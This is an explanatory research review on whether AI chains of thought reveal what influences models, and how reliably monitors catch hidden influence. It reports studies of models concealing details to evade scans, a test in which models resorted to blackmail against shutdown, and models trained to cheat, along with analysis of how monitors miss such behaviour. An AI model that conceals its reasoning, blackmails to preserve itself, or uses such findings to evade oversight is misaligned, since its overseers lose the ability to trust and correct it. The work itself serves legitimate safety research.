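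An agent can also get a perfect M0 by naming every input as an influence, much like the models Cheah and colleagues describe as gaming some earlier tests. Its articulation rate would be 100% for every input, and Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that their score would be perfect. A monitor that flags everything would do equally well. This is another form of over-tainting, because a list of every input omits no influence but doesn't help an auditor find the one that mattered.

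The usual remedy is to measure true negatives, cases where the input had no influence and the monitor raises no flag. Guan and colleagues' full metric multiplies the score by the geometric mean of two true-negative rates, one for each condition. A monitor that flags everything has true-negative rates of zero, so it scores zero overall. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) follows this method and, when the input is present, counts only responses that did not give the target answer.

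Bürger and colleagues leave this correction out because they do not trust the negative labels. An order from B with the remark present can't serve as a negative, since the remark may have influenced it. The remark may also have influenced an order from A, since a wary agent may have chosen A because the forum praise for B seemed planted. A monitor that flagged the remark would then be right, but the metric would count a false alarm. The negative label is reliable only if the auditor can rule out that the input influenced answers other than the one it promotes.

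When the remark is left out of the prompt, the label is certain, because absent text can't have influenced the order. But a crude monitor could then pass the test by checking whether the chain of thought repeats the remark, without working out whether the agent used it. Researchers have not settled on one solution. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports the ratio without any true-negative term, while Fu and colleagues keep only the rate for runs where the input is present. Bürger and colleagues instead checked their judge against 498 hand-assigned labels and found 93% to 95% agreement across three datasets. This makes it less likely that the judge gives positive labels too readily, but it doesn't guard against a model that names every input.

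## How often do models act on influences their reasoning does not mention?

In published experiments, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the influence ranges from about 5% to over 90%, depending on the model, the kind of influence and how it reached the model. Most of these experiments use a simpler count than the M0 score. Researchers add a cue to a prompt, collect the answers that change, and count how many of the chains of thought mention the cue.

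### Hints in exam questions

Turpin, Michael and colleagues established this method in *Language models don't always say what they think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. The features changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

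Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

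DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were plainer, that the model may have changed, and that the standard for acknowledgement was looser. The standard clearly makes a difference, because Young's two ways of scoring the same responses gave different results. For the professor hint, a keyword search, backed by a panel of language models for responses without a match, gave 97.3%. A language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 53.9%. Much of that gap presumably comes from reasoning that repeats the professor's opinion without giving it as a factor in the answer.

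Young compared one run with the hint to one run without it, with the models' randomness turned off. Bürger and colleagues' objection to flip tests applies here because some of the switches may have happened by chance. In those cases the model would have had no influence to acknowledge, so the true disclosure rate may be somewhat higher than 69.7%.

How many mentions a monitor can catch also depends on which text it can read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 influenced responses for keywords related to the hint. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of responses, in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A monitor that reads only final answers would miss most of the mentions. A keyword match doesn't establish that the model presented the hint as a reason, so the mention rates are an upper estimate of how often models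 articulated the influence.

### Asking models to disclose

If models don't mention hints in their reasoning, a developer could tell them to. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this in December 2025 on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. The main experiment used multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, either a tag that marked a wrong answer as verified or a remark that a usually correct user believed that answer. Mehta compared three system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

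| System prompt | Responses that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | 20.7% |
| The same, with a notice that the reasoning is monitored | 21.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for hints and report them | 100% |

The monitoring notice made no statistically significant difference. The instruction to report hints only seemed to solve the problem. When Mehta gave it to models with 220 questions that contained no hint, they reported one in 68.2% of cases, which is over-tainting by the model itself. When asked to name the largest mammal, for example, Claude Opus 4 reported that "Blue Whale" stood out so clearly as the right answer that this might be a hint.

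The instruction had other drawbacks too. In a separate experiment, the models' accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of responses that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta did not pair the questions across conditions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of these changes. The 100% rate also dropped to between 85% and 90% with seven kinds of hint.

The 20.7% figure covers all 1,908 trials with the basic prompt, including those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so there was no influence to disclose. Mehta's outcome counts allow a better estimate. Across the three conditions, the models chose the hinted answer 1,281 times, and 382 of those responses did not mention the hint. All 382 must come from the first two conditions, since every response in the third counted as an acknowledgement. The models therefore followed a hint without mentioning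 it in about 10% of the 3,819 trials in those two conditions, not in the 80% that the 20.7% figure might suggest.

Mehta scored the responses by searching for words such as "hint", "tag" and "notice", and did not check the results against human labels. A response that said "I see no hints here" would match, which may have inflated both the 100% and the 68.2%. After each response, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints. With the basic prompt, 99.4% of the replies confirmed that it had, and Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out. But the question is leading, as Mehta acknowledges, and a model may leave out a hint because it dismissed it.

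### A casual aside or an instruction to conceal

Exam hints are unlike most of what an agent reads. Duzan and Cooper Stickland used details closer to the forum remark about supplier B, and wrote each test item in two matched forms. In the first form of one item, a user choosing between Gmail and Proton Mail mentions in passing that Gmail apparently lobbies against open-source projects. In the second form, the user has already chosen Proton Mail for that reason and asks the model to reason only about the practical merits, without mentioning the lobbying.

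They tested seven reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b. There were four kinds of task:

- everyday choices between two options, such as flights or email services
- ratings from 1 to 10 of poems, essays, job candidates and the urgency of medical cases
- very hard multiple-choice questions, where the correct answers to the worked examples all sat in the same position
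- coding tasks in which the model was free to choose a software library

For the everyday choices and the coding tasks, Duzan and Cooper Stickland ran each task five times without the detail and kept only the tasks where at least four runs agreed. They then added a detail that counted against the model's usual choice and checked whether the model switched. For the ratings, they compared 20 scores with the detail to 20 without, and required a statistically significant shift of at least half a point.

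A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the chain of thought. It was told which detail to look for, which makes its task much easier than a real auditor's, but not whether the model had changed its answer. The table gives the share of changed answers, or of significant shifts for ratings, in which the monitor found the influence.

| Task | Casual aside | Aside with a de-biasing prompt | Instruction to use and conceal the detail | Instruction with added pressure to conceal |
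|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 16% | 5% | 62% | 52% |
| Ratings | 57% | 25% | 68% | 17% |
| Hard multiple choice | 19% | not tested | 60% | 49% |
| Coding | 93% | 57% | 94% | 69% |

Detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower for asides than for instructions in the everyday choices and the multiple-choice questions, 11 points lower for ratings, and about the same for coding. Models told to hide a detail often wrote about that instruction in their reasoning, while models given an aside had nothing to hide and often didn't mention it. The added pressure in the last column came from a system prompt telling the model that automatic scans would look for the detail and that it would score higher if it left no sign of it.

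Some of the switches may have been chance, but chance can't explain all the misses. In the everyday choices, the model switched after the aside in 43% of runs. If 20% of runs would have switched anyway, as four matching runs out of five would suggest, the excess fraction (the share of switches above that baseline) would be (43 − 20) / 43, or about 53%. The monitor found the influence in only 16% of switches, so it would have missed a real influence in more than a third of all switches.

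The comparison between asides and instructions is less reliable. The monitor's prompt counts a case as detected if the reasoning shows the model deferring to the user's request, so writing "they want Proton Mail" can be enough. In the multiple-choice setting, a model that noticed the pattern and dismissed it also counted as detected. The monitor also raised more false alarms under instructions. In the everyday choices, it flagged 39% of the runs in which the model had not followed the instruction, compared with 3% of the runs in which an aside had not changed the choice. Once Duzan and Cooper Stickland take false alarms into account, the monitor no longer detects instructions better than asides for ratings. The low detection rates for asides are therefore more informative than the size of the gap between asides and instructions.

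Those low rates do not seem specific to one monitor. Duzan and Cooper Stickland rescored three of the settings with two other language models and two different prompts. Even when they counted a case as detected if any of the five monitors flagged it, the detection rate for asides was only 27% for everyday choices and 21% for multiple-choice questions.

The monitor could read only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, because Anthropic's interface does not provide the full text. These summaries may have left out influences that the original reasoning disclosed. But detection in the everyday choices was also low for the four models whose full reasoning was available, at 10% to 40%, compared with 9% to 13% for the Claude models.

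### De-biasing prompts and longer chains of facts

A careful developer might write instructions like the de-biasing prompts. The one for everyday choices told the model to focus on price, timing, convenience and features, and not to get sidetracked by background details. It barely changed how often the models switched (from 42.7% to 42.1%), but detection fell from 16% to 5%. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was choosing a flight after the user had mentioned that one airline was reliable. Without the prompt, the model's reasoning listed reliability among that flight's advantages. With the prompt, the model called the timing risk decisive and never mentioned reliability, but still switched to that airline. A developer who read only that reasoning would probably conclude that the prompt had worked.

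Strong enough de-biasing prompts can reduce the influence itself. In an earlier round of coding tests, the strongest version cut the switch rate from 45% to 10%. The prompts made no significant difference to detection when the user had told the model to use the detail and conceal it.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested whether influence is easier to detect when the model has to work out the influencing detail. They replaced the single detail with a series of connected facts scattered through the prompt. For example, airline A operates under licence from one company, which contracts its ground handling to another, which was fined for withholding overtime pay. The chains in the tests had six links for most models but 15 for Sonnet and Opus, because those two could follow six links accurately without writing out their reasoning. The competing option appeared near a similar misdeed that was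 not connected to it, so the model could not just avoid whichever name appeared beside bad news.

In the everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51%. The starting point is 12%, not 16%, because only some of the details could be turned into chains of companies. Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Opus but barely changed for Grok 3 Mini. The monitor still missed about half of the switches. Tracing the links brings the fact into the text, but a model can still omit that the fact settled its choice.

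### Cues that arrive through a tool

In all these experiments, the cue was in the prompt, but agents also get a lot of information through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, placed the same text in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. They tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals the user's politics. Some cues summarised the user's preference, while others were raw emails or browsing histories from which the model had to infer it.

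A second language model judged whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference; mentioning the preference was not enough. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The share of cued answers that followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

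Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded influence in user messages increased. Telling the models about monitoring did not reliably help either, as in Mehta's experiment.

The chain of thought also did little to help a monitor detect tailored answers. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73 at separating them from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Showing it the reasoning as well improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 for user messages, and by no detectable amount for tool results. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly from the reasoning in every condition.

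These results have two caveats. Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call into the transcript themselves, so the models never chose to look anything up. They also counted an answer as following the cue if the model was noncommittal without the cue and took the preferred side with it. Some of those answers might have taken that side by chance.

### Influences that nobody planted

Ordinary inputs can have hidden effects too. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read a sample of applications and suggested factors that might matter, and the researchers' software then produced versions of each application with and without each factor. They reported a factor as a hidden bias if it pushed decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited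 it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in its reasoning for 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected the loan and acceptable when it approved the loan.

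The hidden effects in hiring were similarly small, at about 3 to 5 points. Bürger and colleagues' 8-point threshold would exclude them all, although an effect of this size could matter a great deal to a bank that makes thousands of decisions. The models often disclosed the factors that influenced them. Of the table entries that show no hidden bias, 83% do so because the model had cited the factor.

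An influence may come from the model's values rather than its input. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' values, including preferences for morally good outcomes and for the company that developed them, affect the information they give. On a task requiring rough numerical estimates, Claude models claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased when they were not, while Qwen models explained how their values biased their answers. Taint tracking cannot represent this kind of influence, because there is no input to label or to delete before rerunning the model.

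### From hints to harmful behaviour

Hint experiments show that a model can act on an input, give other reasons for its choice, and get past a monitor that has been told what to look for. This is direct evidence about one kind of harm, in which someone plants a remark to win a sale, a job or a better rating. The harm can occur even if the remark contains no instruction and the model isn't trying to hide anything.

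The experiments are a weaker guide to sabotage or fraud, because a model can adopt a hinted answer in one step, while sabotage or fraud may take many steps to plan. Gema and colleagues note that models may treat the chain of thought as an optional report on tasks like the hint experiments. Baker and colleagues' monitor caught nearly all the cheating when it could read the reasoning, so a model that acknowledges 25% of exam hints would not necessarily sabotage undetected 75% of the time. Gema and colleagues stress that leaving an influence out of the reasoning is not evidence of deliberate concealment.

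Models may also be more likely to acknowledge influences that look improper. In Young's experiment, they acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but an answer they had supposedly given earlier in only 35.5%. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. However, Young's answer-key hint included an explicit instruction to use the information, which may have made models more likely to mention it.

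High detection rates when models are told to conceal are limited evidence in the other direction. Duzan and Cooper Stickland note that those models had no reason of their own to deceive, and that a model with a harmful goal built into its weights might behave differently. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat. Detection of asides fell from 75% to 25% during training for a version of OLMo, but stayed around 90% for gpt-oss-120b. The samples were too small to settle the question.

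Hint tests can also make a monitor look more capable than it is. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a monitor correctly distinguished answers that an authority's hint had changed from those it hadn't. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test gave no evidence that the reasoning had helped the monitor.

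In their other test, which required expertise, three OpenAI models judged analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges could see the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Of 34 analyses that human reviewers had marked incorrect, the judges labelled only 4 incorrect. All three accepted one that described an impossible memory error. A monitor doesn't need such expertise to recognise that a model has deferred to a professor, so one that does well on hints may still fail to recognise harmful reasoning that is fully written out.

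## Does hidden influence go around the text or through it?

Suppose again that the forum remark changes the toner order and the chain of thought never cites it as a factor. The remark may have acted directly on the supplier field, in which case the reasoning would contain no trace of it. Or it may have biased the reasoning, so that the agent dwelt on A's late deliveries and passed over B's. The text would then contain the remark's effects, though not the remark itself. The direct path resembles what security researchers call a covert channel, which carries information through a medium not intended for that purpose.

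### Lampson's three classes of leak

The term comes from Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, which Lampson calls the service, and wants the service to do its job without passing the data to its owner. If the service does the job badly, the customer at least has the wrong results as evidence. A leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson lists seven ways to leak and sorts them into three classes:

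| Class | What carries the information | One of Lampson's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Files or memory that the service can write and another program can read | A temporary file that the owner reads before the service deletes it |
| Legitimate channel | An output that the service is supposed to produce | The bill, which the owner receives and which can encode a few bits |
| Covert channel | Something not intended for information transfer at all | The service's effect on the speed of the system, which another program can observe |

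The last of these is noisy because other programs also slow the system down. Lampson points out that a suitable code would still get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, though it might take a very long time.

To stop every leak, a designer would have to list all the channels and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Forbidding the service to call any other program would work but is impractical. Lampson's alternative is to let the customer decide in advance what goes into each channel, and to have the operating system enforce this, for instance by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk accesses. Because enforcement can take a lot of computing resources, customers who can accept some leakage can instead leave the covert channels open and limit how much information they can carry.

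Limiting a channel's rate gives less protection when the secret is short. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* gives the example of a 512-bit encryption key, which a channel carrying one bit per second would leak in under nine minutes.

### How a prompt reaches an answer

A language model produces each token in a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. In each pass, attention gives the model access to the internal states stored for all earlier tokens, including those of the prompt. When the purchasing agent fills in the supplier field, it can therefore draw on the forum page directly as well as on the reasoning it has written since, so the page's influence doesn't have to go through that reasoning.

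The model also has access to the remark while it writes its reasoning, and the remark can make one sentence slightly more likely than another. Later sentences build on earlier ones, and the order builds on all of them. Less obviously, the remark can change the internal states behind the words without changing the words themselves, so that two identical chains of thought lead to different orders.

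Causal mediation analysis separates these paths by mixing parts of different runs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies it to hints in multiple-choice questions. Let *c* be the reasoning that a model writes without the hint, and *c_h* the reasoning that it writes with the hint. The probabilities below are those of the hinted answer:

```
direct effect   = P(hint in prompt, c)   − P(no hint, c)
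mediated effect = P(no hint, c_h)        − P(no hint, c)
```

In the toner example, the agent orders from B in 45% of runs without the remark and 60% with it, a total effect of 15 percentage points. Suppose an auditor adds the remark to the prompt but keeps the reasoning from the runs without it, and the share of runs with an order from B rises to 48%. The direct effect is then 3 points. If the auditor instead leaves the remark out of the prompt but uses the reasoning from the runs that had it, and the share is 56%, the mediated effect is 11 points. The two effects don't have to add up to the total, because the remark may also change how the model reads its own reasoning.

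### Hints that bypass the reasoning

The paper's main experiments used three small models and looked at chains of thought that did not disclose the hint. The path of influence depended on the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the direct and mediated effects were often about the same size. When a metadata tag in the prompt gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger. When black squares marked the right answers in the worked examples and the suggested answer in the question, the mediated effect was generally larger. The paper's explanation is that the tag gives the model an answer that its reasoning only has to justify, while the squares are subtler, so the model still has to work out part of the answer in its reasoning.

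A cruder test in the same paper suggests the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the model still gave the hinted answer. If the influence had bypassed the text, the answer should have stayed the same. When the hint was black squares, the answer changed in up to 72% of cases on two larger models. When it was the metadata tag, the answer hardly ever changed, except for one model on one dataset.

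The language model that judged whether a chain disclosed the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Some chains counted as silent must therefore have mentioned the hint, which could inflate the mediated effect. The researchers repeated the three-dots test and one other test on chains that contained none of the hint's wording, and both findings held.

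In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tested whether models bypass their written reasoning. They overwrote the internal states at the reasoning tokens and compared the damage with that from overwriting matched control positions. In some cases the difference was close to zero, even though the reasoning looked plausible. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend on their written reasoning more than larger models without such tuning.

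So some influence does go around the text. But when a metadata tag contains the answer, the model has nothing to work out, and much of what agents do is harder than that.

### When the model needs its reasoning

A common explanation of the hint experiments is rationalisation: the model has already settled on an answer internally and writes the reasoning to justify it. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argued on this basis that a chain of thought becomes monitorable once the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger and colleagues object that a model may need its reasoning for the task and still not need it for the influence that the monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels of necessity, each stricter than the one before, and illustrate them with a diagnosis in which the patient's age matters:

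| Level | What the model needs the chain of thought for | In the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose without reasoning |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must first convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in a single forward pass |
| 2 | Processing the influence as well | Age biases the working-out, and the model cannot add its effect separately at the end |
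| 3.m | At least *m* consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the influence | The model has to reason about age at some length |

Even the top level doesn't guarantee disclosure, since a model might reason about age internally while writing about something else.

Bürger and colleagues tested for Level 1 by starting the model's response with "The final answer is:", which made it answer immediately, and measuring the probability of the target answer. If this was below 1%, they concluded that the model could not have had the answer before it reasoned, which rules out rationalisation. They then recalculated the earlier score, the rate of articulation relative to the minimum rate of influence, for these cases alone and called it M1.

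This requires hard questions with many possible answers, so that the model rarely guesses right. Three of the datasets meet the requirement:

- thyroid patients, with 10 possible conditions and 22 attributes such as age, medication and laboratory values
- DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patients with 48 possible diseases, described through interview questions and answers
- Olympic athletes, whose sport (one of 14) the model must infer from eight facts such as height, weight and host city

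The fourth dataset, multiple-choice questions with hints, was a comparison. The main results come from Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The team also tested Qwen3-4B and two Gemma 4 models, the larger of which has 31 billion parameters.

For each patient and attribute, they deleted the sentence stating the attribute and compared how often the model still reached the correct answer. They aimed for 2,000 chains of thought with the sentence and 2,000 without it, but dropped an attribute early if the first 200 chains without the sentence suggested an effect below 3 percentage points. An attribute also had to pass the 8-point threshold for more than five patients with the same condition, so that a quirk of wording in one prompt would not count. The experiments took about 5,000 GPU-hours.

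On the hinted questions, Qwen3-8B disclosed hints less often than it should have, in line with earlier studies. M1 was undefined there because the model didn't need its reasoning to reach the hinted answers. On the thyroid cases, the model did need its reasoning, and it still failed to disclose what influenced its answers. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and "query on thyroxine", which records whether there is a question about the patient's use of that thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a factor, and both scores were close to zero. The DDXPlus cases showed clear failures for sex and age. Scores for two other attributes, a family history of anaemia and the host city of the Games, were also below 1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

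The judge that labelled the chains is unlikely to have caused this. Bürger and colleagues told it to count even brief or collective references (such as "not on any medications that affect thyroid") if they formed part of an inference. They also read ten chains for each failure by hand and agreed with the judge every time.

It is less clear what the influence consists of. The comparison is between a prompt that states the patient's sex and one that doesn't, not between a man and a woman. In the example prompts, the thyroxine sentence only reports that there is no such query, which hardly seems a reason for a diagnosis. Sex could be a legitimate reason, since Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model may silently apply different normal ranges to men and women, as a doctor might.

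Two of the other models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, gave some hinted answers only after reasoning, and they too didn't disclose hints in those cases. So rationalisation can't explain every failure to disclose, even in the hint experiments.

### Holding the reasoning fixed

These results do not rule out a bypass, in which the model uses its reasoning to interpret the laboratory values and applies the patient's sex only in the final forward pass (Level 1). To check this, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought that Qwen3-8B had written without the attribute for patients with compensated hypothyroidism. They interrupted each chain at 20 evenly spaced points, forced an immediate answer, and found the earliest point after which the leading answer no longer changed. At that point, they restored the attribute to the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed, and measured the probability of the correct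 diagnosis again. The attribute could therefore affect the answer only in a single forward pass.

Keeping the words fixed is not enough for this purpose. If the model reprocesses the same words after a changed prompt, it recalculates the internal states behind them with the attribute in view. The team therefore froze those states too, and ran a second version in which they froze only the words. The table gives the direct effect as a share of the total effect:

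| What stays fixed | Patient's sex | Query on thyroxine |
|---|---|---|
| Words and internal states | 7% | 14% |
| Words only | 8% | 22% |

Most of the influence went through the text. For the thyroxine query, a modest part seems to have passed through the model's internal states while the words stayed the same. But the larger part of both effects appeared only when the model could write different words, although those words almost never gave the attribute as a factor. These failures are at Level 2 by Bürger and colleagues' definition.

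The measurements cover 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query, with one condition and one fairly small model. They also compare the direct effect on a forced early answer with the total effect on the final one, so subtracting 7% from 100% gives only a rough figure for the mediated share. The direct effect also depends on the stopping point, and was close to zero at the start and end of the chains and higher in between. At the chosen point the model has already settled on an answer, so a late addition to the prompt may have little effect on it. Still, direct effects of 7% and 14% are far below what a bypass would produce.

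This is closer to implicit flow than to a covert channel. The patient's sex apparently influenced what the model wrote next, but the model did not give it as a reason. Denning and Denning's one-line program, however, has a single branch and always follows the same path for the same input. A chain of thought can branch at every token, and an attribute may shift the odds only slightly each time.

### Nudged reasoning

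In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call this "nudged reasoning" and show how a hint's effect can build up. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

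The model gave the hinted answer more often as more sentences were copied. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint was no longer in the prompt, so the copied text alone carried the bias. The model did not immediately reject the copied reasoning as flawed. Hinted chains also contained 30% fewer uses of "Wait", a word these models often use when they start to reconsider.

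The method itself produces part of this rise. Macar and colleagues chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and copying enough of any chain that ends in a wrong answer will probably lead the model to that answer. The gradual shape of the rise is more informative because it counts against the idea that the hint produces one glaring error that a careful reader could find.

They found a similar pattern in hiring decisions by Qwen3-8B, which read identical résumés under names stereotypically associated with Black women or White men. The presence or absence of certain types of sentence in the reasoning, such as remarks that a previous job was too senior, accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions on average. The effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This result comes from a regression, so it doesn't prove that the sentences caused the decisions, but separate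 tests found that such sentences do shift the outcome.

Nudging could explain the thyroid results, but so could the silent use of different normal ranges. Bürger and colleagues also allow that the model may reason about the attribute internally without writing it down. Freezing the reasoning does not distinguish between these explanations. Level 2 is also compatible with an influence that acts in just one or two decisive places, so the thyroid effects may be less diffuse than those of the professor's hint.

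### Can nudges support a complex scheme?

One reassuring argument about nudged reasoning is that a hidden goal can silently bias a judgement but cannot guide a scheme with many dependent steps without being revealed. To make one sentence more likely than another because it serves the goal, the model must recognise within a single forward pass that it does. Planning a scheme with many dependent steps also needs working memory. The model's working memory is the chain of thought, which the monitor reads, so the model cannot use it to work out how best to pursue the goal without revealing that goal.

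Some evidence supports this. Macar and colleagues also studied a test scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took chains of thought in which four reasoning models resorted to blackmail, removed individual sentences, and let the models continue. Sentences that laid out a plan tended to have the largest effect on the outcome when their content was removed and did not reappear. Statements about self-preservation were easy to remove and made almost no difference. So the blackmail depended on planning in the text, although the models' stated motive seems to have mattered little. But the prompt had told the models that nobody would see their notes, so they had no reason to hide their planning, and the study does not show whether they could have planned without writing it down.

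Bürger and colleagues' results are compatible with the argument but narrow its scope. A hard task does not guarantee that an influence will be visible, because the reasoning may be necessary for the answer, and even for the influence, while the influence stays unstated. The argument can now apply only to Level 3.m, where the influence itself takes many steps to process. Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to become monitorable there for large enough *m*, provided that training has not taught the model to hide its reasoning, but they did not test this. They think the near-perfect detection in Emmons and colleagues' experiments very likely came from that level.

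Duzan and Cooper Stickland's chains of company facts are a partial test, because a model could plausibly process a simple aside in a single forward pass but had to trace the links in writing. Even then, the monitor missed about half of the switches in the everyday choices, probably because only the tracing takes many steps. Once the model has worked out that an airline is connected to withheld overtime pay, it may need only one more step to count that against the airline. The chains also have to get longer as models improve, since Sonnet and Opus could trace longer ones than the other models without writing out the links.

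Much harm requires no scheming by the model. Bürger and colleagues describe a hypothetical model deciding whether to answer a borderline request. Its awareness of being in training biases its reasoning towards answering, although it never devotes a step to deceiving its developers. A more ordinary case is a purchasing agent that slightly favours supplier B across thousands of orders. If someone planted the forum remark to win those orders, that person has already done the planning, so the agent doesn't need to. In Lampson's terms, the single forward pass limits the channel's capacity but doesn't close it, and a choice between A and B takes only one bit.

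### Where the comparison with covert channels fails

Lampson's service works for its owner, who is waiting for the data. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also includes cooperation in its definition of a *covert channel*, which lets "two cooperating entities" transfer information against the system's policy. Millen likewise describes a planted program that encodes the data and a second program that must run at the same time to receive it. Hidden influence doesn't require a sender and receiver who cooperate. Whoever wrote the forum remark may count as a sender, but the agent is not cooperating with them. The sentence about a patient's sex has no sender in this sense, so there is no encoded message for an auditor to decode.

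Attention to the prompt also fits Lampson's definition of a covert channel poorly, because its purpose is to carry information from the prompt to the output. An agent whose orders could not depend on what it had read would be useless. A designer could close just the direct path, for instance by having a second copy of the model place the order after reading the reasoning but not the forum page. Macar and colleagues' transplants come close to this arrangement, and the hint still had an influence. The direct effects in the thyroid cases suggest that closing that path would remove perhaps a tenth of the influence there.

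Of Lampson's three classes, the reasoning text most resembles the bill, because it is a legitimate output whose content can vary with something it does not report. Millen notes that researchers now call the misuse of legitimate channels "information hiding", and reasoning that carried a secret code would count as an example.

The security literature does not draw the boundary consistently. Sabelfeld and Myers count implicit flows among the covert channels, along with probabilistic channels, which change how often an observer sees each output. By that classification, the influence of a patient's sex is covert even though it passes through the text. They add that what an observer can see determines which covert channels matter. A doctor who reads a single diagnosis cannot notice the effect of the patient's sex, but an auditor who can rerun the model can measure it.

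## How much can any reader of the text recover?

A monitor usually gets one prompt and one chain of thought, and it cannot rerun the model. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on how well any monitor, however good, can do in this position. The limit depends on how much information the reasoning carries about whatever the monitor is looking for.

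### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a coding agent cheats in half of its runs. Before reading anything, a monitor has one bit of uncertainty about whether the agent cheated in a given run, the same as for a coin toss. Reasoning that always reveals the cheating carries the full bit, while reasoning that reads the same either way carries none. Reasoning that lets the monitor be 90% sure leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits. Formulas often use natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

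Anwar and colleagues describe an agent with four variables:

```
X → Z        the prompt affects the reasoning
X, Z → O     the prompt and the reasoning affect the output
X, O → Y     the prompt and the output determine the attribute
```

X is the whole prompt, Z is the chain of thought, and O is the final answer or action. Y is the attribute that the monitor looks for, such as whether the agent's code cheats on its tests. An arrow also runs directly from the prompt to the output, which allows for effects that bypass the reasoning.

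### The limit on a monitor's gain

Imagine two ideal monitors that know all the true probabilities. One reads only the prompt, and the other also reads the reasoning. Neither sees the output. Both guess Y, and δ is the difference between their accuracies. Anwar and colleagues prove that:

```
0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))
```

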